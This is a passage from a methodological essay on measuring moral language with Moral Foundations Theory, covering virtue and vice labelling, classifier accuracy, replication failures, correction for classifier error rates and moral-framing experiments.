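Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons for merging the poles when they built Mformer. The first is that virtue and vice are loosely defined and that cultures disagree about which is which, for example about whether defying a ruler is right or wrong. The problem is less serious for Care, because few people anywhere praise cruelty to a child. A researcher can also avoid much of the problem by labelling what the writer approves of, without deciding whether the writer is right.

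Their second reason is that some earlier work treated the distinction between virtue and vice as a matter of sentiment, which they call "somewhat naïve" because no theory justifies it. The sentence about the firefighters supports their point. But the objection is to measuring polarity by sentiment, and it doesn't apply to annotators who read a text and judge whether it praises or condemns.

The third reason is practical. Choosing a pole as well as a foundation gives annotators another chance to err or disagree. If they identify the foundation correctly in 80 percent of cases and then choose the right pole in 85 percent of those, only 68 percent of their ten-way labels are correct. Many datasets also lack pole labels. Among the texts that Nguyen and colleagues used, only the tweets come from a corpus that records both poles, so a ten-label Mformer would have lost 60 percent of its data. This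 was probably reason enough for a team building a general-purpose classifier in 2023 to leave polarity out. Nguyen and colleagues say that polarity needs more careful treatment than they could give it.

### What merging the poles hides

The Twitter corpus shows how a merged score can conceal the difference between Loyalty and Betrayal. The table gives the percentage of tweets on two topics that at least half the annotators labelled Loyalty or Betrayal, calculated from Hoover and colleagues' counts.

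| Topic | Loyalty | Betrayal | Either, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | 9.9 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Baltimore protests | 6.7 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

With five labels, Loyalty appears somewhat more common in the Baltimore tweets than in the Black Lives Matter tweets. With ten labels, which count the positive and negative poles separately, expressions of solidarity outnumber talk of betrayal by three to one in the Black Lives Matter tweets, while betrayal is clearly more common in the Baltimore tweets.

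In a 2020 study described by Nguyen and colleagues, Negar Mokhberian and others examined how news outlets wrote about topics such as immigration and elections. Conservative-leaning outlets tended to stress the virtues of Purity, such as austerity and sacredness, while liberal-leaning outlets tended to condemn its vices, such as dirtiness. A Purity score that combined virtues and vices could make the two groups look alike.

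Some evidence suggests that positive and negative messages also spread differently. Fu and Rizoiu cite a 2025 study by Ashwin Rao and others of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they report found that negative moral framing raises endorsement. The study also found that pseudo-experts used markedly more negative framing than public health experts, especially for Care and Authority. The pseudo-experts included members of the "Disinformation Dozen", whom a campaign group had blamed for up to 65 percent of anti-vaccine content on Facebook and Twitter.

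Merged labels would hide this pattern, because a plea to protect elderly neighbours and an accusation that doctors are killing their patients would both count as Care. The finding is a good reason to measure the poles separately, but it does not establish that negative framing itself made people share the messages. The study was observational, and accounts that often accuse others may also have more partisan followers or post about more divisive subjects.

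### How well classifiers score the poles

The best direct comparison of ten labels with five is Fu and Rizoiu's test of their classifier, CHARM, on MFTCXplain, the corpus of tweets in four languages. The middle row of the table gives the F1, calculated from the corpus's base rates, of a program that flags every text for every label.

| | Ten labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM's F1 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
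| F1 from flagging every text | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| CHARM's AUC | 0.83 | 0.79 |

CHARM's F1 is lower with ten labels than with five, mostly because each label is rarer. Its F1 exceeds that of flagging every text by 0.22 with ten labels and by 0.15 with five, and its AUC is slightly higher with ten. CHARM therefore ranks texts by pole at least as well as it ranks them by foundation. Anyone who needs a yes or no for each text will still get more wrong answers with ten labels.

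The annotators' highlights seem to help with the poles more than the hate-speech signal does. Removing the highlights lowers the ten-label F1 from 0.47 to 0.42, while removing the hate-speech signal lowers it only to 0.45. The smaller drop could easily be noise, and AUC stays at 0.83 without the hate-speech signal.

CHARM's AUC on the ten labels is also 0.33 higher than that of MoralBERT, the older set of ten classifiers. The gap reflects MoralBERT's unsuitability for the test more than CHARM's strength. MoralBERT's AUC is about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and, as in the comparison with Mformer, only CHARM had trained on tweets from this corpus. On the Brazilian Instagram comments, which neither had trained on, the lead shrinks to 0.21. CHARM still had an advantage there because its training data included Portuguese tweets.

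Prompted models have done poorly on the same Instagram comments. Vargas and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the best F1 for moral labels was 0.38. Their prompts asked for only the most prominent of the ten labels, while annotators could give a comment up to three, so the models could not find every label on comments that had more than one. A prompt that allowed several labels, or a newer model, might do better.

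Results also differ between the poles of one foundation. In Fu and Rizoiu's hand check of 100 COVID-19 tweets, CHARM's AUC was 0.86 for Care and 0.71 for Harm, although Harm was the more common label. The annotators also agreed less about Harm (kappa 0.25) than about Care (0.49). These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they are a reason to check each pole separately before comparing the amounts of Care and Harm in a collection.

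### Why researchers merge the poles anyway

Several teams collected or predicted ten labels but then used five. Hoover and colleagues merged the poles to train their first classifiers, and Vargas and colleagues trained theirs on the five foundations and a non-moral label. Fu and Rizoiu likewise merged CHARM's scores for their COVID-19 study because several poles were too rare.

Which poles are rare depends on the material. Vargas and colleagues classed some Instagram comments as hate speech. Among those for which annotators agreed on any moral label, they agreed on Harm in 40 percent, Care in 0.7 percent and Authority in 0.2 percent. About 96 percent of all the agreed labels were negative. Only seven of the comments had an agreed Authority label, which is too few for a classifier to learn the positive pole of that foundation.

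The COVID-19 tweets seemed to have the opposite problem. In CHARM's scores, the positive poles were much better represented than the negative ones. But in a hand check of 100 tweets, the majority votes gave 102 negative labels and 52 positive ones. The two results may be compatible, because Fu and Rizoiu chose those tweets to cover different foundations and intensities rather than to represent the whole collection. CHARM may also have missed many negative labels. Before dropping a pole as too rare, a researcher should read a random sample of the texts to find out whether the pole is rare in them or only in the tool's output.

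### Choosing between ten labels and five

Five labels are enough to identify which moral concerns a debate involves, for example whether people discuss vaccination in terms of Care or Purity. They are also better for comparing cultures that disagree about whether defiance is admirable, and for training on corpora without pole labels.

Ten labels are worth the extra work when a study needs to distinguish the positive pole of a foundation from the negative one. A study of whether health officials encourage people or accuse them needs separate scores for Care and Harm, and a study of whether a party talks more about loyal citizens or about traitors needs separate scores for Loyalty and Betrayal. The researcher should state which definition of polarity the labels follow and avoid mixing sources that use different definitions. Results from a classifier trained on the Twitter corpus and from the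 eMFD may both include a column called "vice", but the two columns measure different things.

Each pole also needs enough examples to check how accurately it is scored. If a pole occurs in 2 percent of texts, a random sample of 1,500 will contain about 30 examples, which is barely enough to estimate recall. If only one or two poles are that rare, a researcher can merge the poles of the affected foundations and leave the rest separate, for example by reporting Care and Harm separately but giving a single figure for both poles of Purity.

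As with Equality and Proportionality, it is safer to label the poles separately by hand and merge the labels later. When merging a classifier's scores, taking the higher one can understate the probability that the foundation is present. Suppose a tweet gets a probability of 0.4 for Care and 0.5 for Harm. Few short texts carry both poles, so the chance that the tweet carries at least one is close to the sum, 0.9. Most of the uncertainty is about which pole it carries. Adding the scores only works if they are close to true probabilities.

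For texts in which people reject a foundation or quote their opponents, such as anarchist forums or political satire, even ten labels are too few. A better scheme would mark the foundation, whether the conduct described upholds or violates it, and whether the writer approves of that conduct. "Obedience is for cowards" would then be labeled Authority, upheld, disapproved. Annotators could make both added judgments quickly for most short texts. A prompted model could try them too, but a researcher would first have to test its answers against hand labels.

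## From text scores to claims about people

The best-known claim that researchers have made with Moral Foundations Theory is that American liberals rely mostly on Care and Fairness, while conservatives rely on all five foundations more equally. Graham, Haidt and Nosek argued this in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), which reported four studies. In two of them, people answered questions about their moral views. In another, people said how much money they would want for breaking various taboos, and the fourth study used texts. In the taboo study, liberals did not put a higher price on Care and Fairness than conservatives did, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek attributed to conservatives' general reluctance to trade moral rules for money.

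### The sermons

Graham, Haidt and Nosek first tried speeches from party conventions, but these contained too many policy proposals and appeals to the political centre for a word count to pick out the moral content. They instead used 69 sermons from Unitarian Universalist churches (very liberal) and 34 from Southern Baptist churches (very conservative).

They counted how often each word in their new dictionary appeared and picked out the 23 words and stems whose frequency differed most between the churches. Raters who did not know which church a passage came from then read 3,281 uses of these words in context. They scored a use 1 if the preacher supported the foundation, −1 if the preacher rejected it and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant.

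| Foundation | Unitarian, % of words | Baptist, % of words | Unitarian, rating in context | Baptist, rating in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Four of the five word counts differed in the predicted direction. The loyalty count did not, because Unitarians talked more about communities, groups, individuals and nations. But they often did so to praise individuality or question the group, and Baptists scored higher on loyalty when the words were rated in context.

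That reversal is weaker than it looks because the ratings are averages per use and don't reflect how often preachers used the words. Multiplying the rating by the word count gives a rough measure of net support, and the Unitarians still lead on Loyalty (0.52 × 0.26 = 0.14, against 0.22 × 0.44 = 0.10). This calculation assumes that the rated words are typical of the whole list. The Care ratings are also weak evidence because they are based on "war" and words beginning with "violen". Baptists used "war" only 18 times, mostly to describe a struggle between heaven and hell.

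A bigger problem is that the two churches differ in theology as well as politics. The Purity words that the raters read were "holy", "sin", "sins" and words beginning with "sinner". Baptists would probably preach about sin more than Unitarians even if the two groups voted the same way.

### The replications

Jeremy Frimer, who helped create MFD 2.0, published two replications and six extensions of the sermon study in 2020. Only 30 percent of the effects replicated, and on average they were about 38 times smaller than the originals.

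The original difference for Purity was 0.99 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Baptist sermon would have a higher Purity score than a random Unitarian one about 76 percent of the time. An effect 38 times smaller would reduce this to 51 percent.

Some shrinkage was likely, because the 2009 study had only 103 sermons and compared two extremes, but shrinkage on this scale means that the sermon result does not generalise. Wang and Inbar suggest that studies of ideology and moral language disagree because word counts are unreliable when the words are rare, and because many researchers examined a single issue, on which one side may happen to moralise more.

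The claim about people's own answers has held up much better. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* (Kraft and Klemmensen, 2023) lists studies from Sweden, the Netherlands and South Korea that found political differences similar to the American ones. Liberals and conservatives describe their values differently, but that doesn't mean they write or speak differently.

### Politicians and their audiences

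In 2018, Joanna Sterling and John Jost analysed 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 US residents. Liberals wrote more about Fairness, and conservatives wrote more about Loyalty, Authority and Purity, as the theory predicts. The difference for Care depended on political sophistication. Among people with little of it, liberals used more language about harm, but among the most sophisticated, conservatives used more.

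Sterling and Jost also analysed 59,000 tweets from 388 members of Congress, and the results fitted the theory less well. Liberal members used more Care and Fairness words and conservative members used more Authority words, but liberals also used more Loyalty and Purity words.

Wang and Inbar studied tweets and speeches by members of Congress and found that the differences between the parties changed as each gained or lost power. Both parties used more moral language in Congress when they were in the minority. A researcher who compared the parties in a single year could therefore mistake the effect of being in opposition for an effect of ideology.

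Politicians also adapt to their listeners. Kraft and Klemmensen describe a study by Benjamin Enke, who found that members of Congress use moral language that matches their voters' values. In presidential elections, differences between the parties' moral language tend to fade after the primaries, when candidates start addressing the whole country. Convention speeches, which mainly address supporters, do show some differences. *From Barack Obama to Donald Trump* finds that in speeches from 2008 to 2020, Republicans appealed more to Authority, while Democrats appealed mostly to Care. A politician's scores may therefore reflect the audience's values more than the politician's own.

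Two politicians can also get the same score and mean different things. Kraft and Klemmensen tested this by finding sentences that contained words from MFD 2.0, removing the moral word and comparing the meanings of the remaining text. Liberal and conservative politicians used similar moral words in different contexts. The difference was largest for Loyalty in the United States and for Fairness in Britain.

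Different contexts could reflect different topics. If one party talks about fair wages and the other about fair trade, they may still agree about what fairness is. Kraft and Klemmensen therefore also examined presidential debates, in which both candidates have to discuss the same topics. This is a sensible check, though candidates can still steer an answer towards a favourite policy.

### Predicting people's values from their posts

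In 2021, Brendan Kennedy and others directly tested whether people's moral values can be inferred from what they write. They compared about 108,000 Facebook posts by some 2,700 people with those people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Language was related to the answers, but how closely depended on the foundation. Across several methods of analysing the text, Purity was the easiest foundation to predict and Fairness the hardest.

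Religion probably explains why Purity leads even though annotators and classifiers often struggle with it. Someone who writes about church most weeks will probably score high for Purity on the questionnaire, even if none of their posts makes a moral point. Hardly any everyday topic would similarly identify people who care about fairness, and most people say they care about it.

If so, the study supports predicting values from everything a person writes, which differs from adding up moral labels. For example, a post about a church picnic is useful evidence about its author's values, but an annotator should label it non-moral.

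### How rare moral talk is

Profiles built from moral labels also have a practical problem because most people rarely moralise. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and others asked people how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average answer was about 21.5 percent. The team then analysed 50,961 snippets of speech from 542 Americans who used an app that recorded them at random moments. Trained students found moral content in 4.7 percent of the snippets, including 0.8 percent with only general words such as "right" or "wrong".

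The team concludes that morality is much less prominent in everyday talk than people think. But the comparison is not quite fair, because people estimated the share of whole conversations that touch on morality, while the students judged short snippets. If a conversation had five snippets, each with an independent 4.7 percent chance of being moral, 21 percent of conversations would contain at least one moral snippet. Moral remarks tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the gap between 21.5 and 4.7 percent probably exaggerates people's error.

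The participants weren't typical either. They came from four existing studies on a meditation course, couples coping with breast cancer, recently separated adults, and older people. Purity was more common than Fairness in the recordings, largely because of the meditation study's participants, who may have talked more about spiritual matters.

A BERT classifier found moral content in only 2.2 percent of 111,886 Facebook posts. The average user had about 31 posts, and so less than one moral post, which is too few to build a five-part moral profile. Researchers can either collect more posts per user or study only people who moralise a lot and give up claims about everyone else.

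### When most flags are wrong

A tool's errors also matter more when a label is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of texts express Care, and that a tool flags 70 percent of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other texts. Out of 1,000 texts, it would correctly flag 35 of the 50 that express Care and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. It would flag 130 texts in total, or 13 percent, and 73 percent of those flags would be wrong.

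A researcher who knows the two error rates can correct the total. The share of texts that the tool flags is

flagged = recall × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify which 35 of the 130 flags are right.

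The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Suppose a researcher uses 10 percent in the formula, but the true rate in the new texts is 12 percent. The tool then flags 14.9 percent of texts, and the formula returns 8.2 percent instead of the true 5 percent. If the true rate is 8 percent, the formula returns 1.8 percent. To measure a 10 percent false alarm rate to within 2 percentage points, a researcher needs about 860 hand-labelled texts that don't express Care. These texts should come from the collection under study, because error rates from a published benchmark may not apply to it.

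The Facebook figure of 2.2 percent is the share of posts that a classifier flagged as moral. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 2 percent would flag almost that many even if no post were moral, and one with low recall would miss many moral posts. The recordings are better evidence that moral talk is rare, because people labelled all of them.

### False differences between groups

Researchers often hope that a tool's errors will cancel out when they compare two groups. The table shows four cases, with all figures in percent.

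| Case | True share, A / B | Recall, A / B | False alarms, A / B | Flagged, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 10 / 5 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 10 | 16 / 13 |
| Different recall | 5 / 5 | 70 / 50 | 10 / 10 | 13 / 12 |
| Different false alarms | 5 / 5 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 5 | 13 / 8.25 |
| Different false alarms and true shares | 5 / 8 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 5 | 13 / 10.2 |

When both groups have the same error rates, the tool shrinks the real difference from 5 points to 3 but gets its direction right. Different false alarm rates are much more damaging. They create a difference of almost 5 points between two identical groups, and in the last case they reverse a real difference. Different recall matters less here because few texts express Care.

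Collecting more texts doesn't remove the false difference. With 10,000 posts per group, the false difference in the third case would be more than ten times its standard error, so it would be highly statistically significant. Researchers need to hand-label a sample from each group and correct each group's total using that group's error rates.

A real example comes from Reddit posts about family, where MFD 2.0 linked mothers with Care and fathers with Authority. The dictionary counts the word "mother" itself towards Care and "father" towards Authority, which produced different false positives in each group of posts. The difference between the groups was not significant in Mformer's scores.

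### Who retweets whom

Fu and Rizoiu used their classifier, CHARM, to study whether moral language predicts who endorses whom on Twitter. They gave each user in their COVID-19 data a moral profile and treated retweets as endorsements. They then trained a model to distinguish pairs in which one user had retweeted the other more than five times from pairs with no endorsement.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
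|---|---|
| Everything | 0.92 |
| Everything except moral profiles | 0.90 |
| Everything except past interactions | 0.85 |
| Only the author's moral profile | 0.84 |
| Only the retweeter's moral profile | 0.72 |

Moral profiles predict retweets fairly well on their own, but they improve prediction by only 0.02 when added to the other information. Fu and Rizoiu emphasise that the author's profile predicts better than the retweeter's, and conclude that endorsement depends more on how authors frame their posts. The author's profile may instead predict better because popular accounts appear in many of the endorsed pairs, so a model can do well by learning what their profiles look like, whatever made those accounts popular.

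Users also tended to retweet people with similar profiles. The correlation between the scores of the retweeter and the person retweeted was highest for Loyalty (0.46) and lowest for Purity (0.27). The correlations were far lower in networks rewired at random so that each user gave and received as many retweets as before, so a few very active users did not produce the pattern. However, the rewiring ignores politics and subject matter. For example, two nurses who retweet each other's posts about protecting patients will have similar Care scores because they have the same job.

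In 2016, Morteza Dehghani and others reported that Purity was the only foundation on which differences between two people's tweets predicted their distance in a network. Fu and Rizoiu later found that Purity had the weakest link of the five foundations. The two teams used different tools, topics and measures of connection, so either result could be right for its own data, but neither safely supports a general claim about Purity.

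Fu and Rizoiu describe their result as an association. To find out whether moral framing causes endorsement, researchers have to change the framing and leave everything else the same.

### Experiments with moral framing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's values instead of one's own. An environmentalist might tell conservatives that protecting nature is patriotic. If people endorse messages because the moral language matches their values, reframing should increase support.

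Some experiments found that moral framing can change political support. Robb Willer and others tested descriptions of a presidential candidate with a progressive economic programme on 4,138 people. The candidate got more support when he appealed to patriotism, family and tradition than when he appealed to equality and social justice, and the gains came from conservatives and moderates. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of such experiments, concludes that moral appeals can shift attitudes, particularly when they fit the audience's ideology. But it reports that non-moral appeals were sometimes equally or more persuasive, and that some moral appeals backfired.

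Newer tests are less encouraging. In 2026, Darren Hawkins, Christopher Karpowitz and others found no evidence that reframing political positions in terms of moral foundations changed support for them among liberals or conservatives. A well-known experiment on patriotic appeals for the environment has also failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a replication database. The replication studies, by Voit and others, found that conservative framing did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

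*Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) studied 715 US adults and found no benefit from matching a message to people's own moral foundations, although a mismatch made messages seem less effective. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, argue that reframing climate messages works when researchers avoid incorrect assumptions. Judging by the title, one such assumption may be that liberals and conservatives have very different morals.

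These failures don't directly contradict the retweet study, because reframing is usually meant to persuade people who disagree, whereas people mostly retweet messages they already agree with. Moral language could affect which of those messages they pass on without changing anyone's mind.

Experiments on messages that people already favour are therefore a closer comparison. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes one in which liberals were much more willing to support a message against separating migrant families when it appealed to the individualizing foundations than when it appealed to the binding ones. There was some evidence that their reluctance was slightly stronger when they would be sharing it publicly. Conservatives supported a message about border control equally under either framing.

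This suggests that framing has some causal effect on endorsement, at least for liberals. It does not support a general rule that people share whatever matches their own foundations, and researchers can't estimate the size of the effect from correlations in a retweet network.

### Whether ideology comes first

The political scientists Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and others think that people's politics shape their moral intuitions more than the reverse. Moral Foundations Theory is often taken to imply the opposite, for example that someone becomes a conservative because they feel strongly about authority and tradition.

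In 2017, Smith, Hatemi and others reported that people's moral foundations are less heritable than their political ideology, which fits poorly with the theory's claim that the foundations are innate and a source of ideology. In 2019, Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith analysed surveys that questioned the same people more than once. People's ideology predicted their later answers about moral foundations, but their answers about the foundations did not predict their later ideology. One interpretation is that people adopt moral views that justify their politics.

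Graham and colleagues claim only that evolution provides a first draft of the moral mind, which upbringing and culture then revise. A questionnaire given to adults measures the revised version. Political parties are part of culture, so under this theory, joining one could change how much a person says they value loyalty. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, people also influence one another's judgments. Measurement error may also contribute, since a noisy questionnaire makes a trait look less heritable and less predictive than it is.

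This answer preserves the claim that the foundations are innate but weakens the claim about politics. If ideology shapes how strongly adults endorse each foundation, differences in endorsement can't fully explain why some people are liberal and others conservative. Better measurement could still show that ideology and endorsement have some influence on each other.

The answers may also depend on which group people have in mind. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) varied the target group in two experiments with 958 people and found that the effect of ideology on moral values depended on it. When asked about obedience in general, people may think of the police or the army, and liberals may like those institutions less than they like obedience itself.

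The same thing can happen in text. A tweet demanding respect for the police and one demanding respect for public health officials both express Authority. Conservatives will probably look more concerned with Authority in a collection of tweets about policing, but liberals could easily look more concerned with it in tweets about lockdowns. Before concluding that one side values authority more, a researcher should check whether the difference persists across topics that involve different authorities.

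To tell whether ideology or moral concern came first, researchers need posts by the same people over several years, rather than scores from a single period, and independent evidence of when those people's politics changed. The theory's account of politics would gain support if their moral language usually changed before their politics, but Hatemi and Smith would have the better explanation if it usually changed afterwards.
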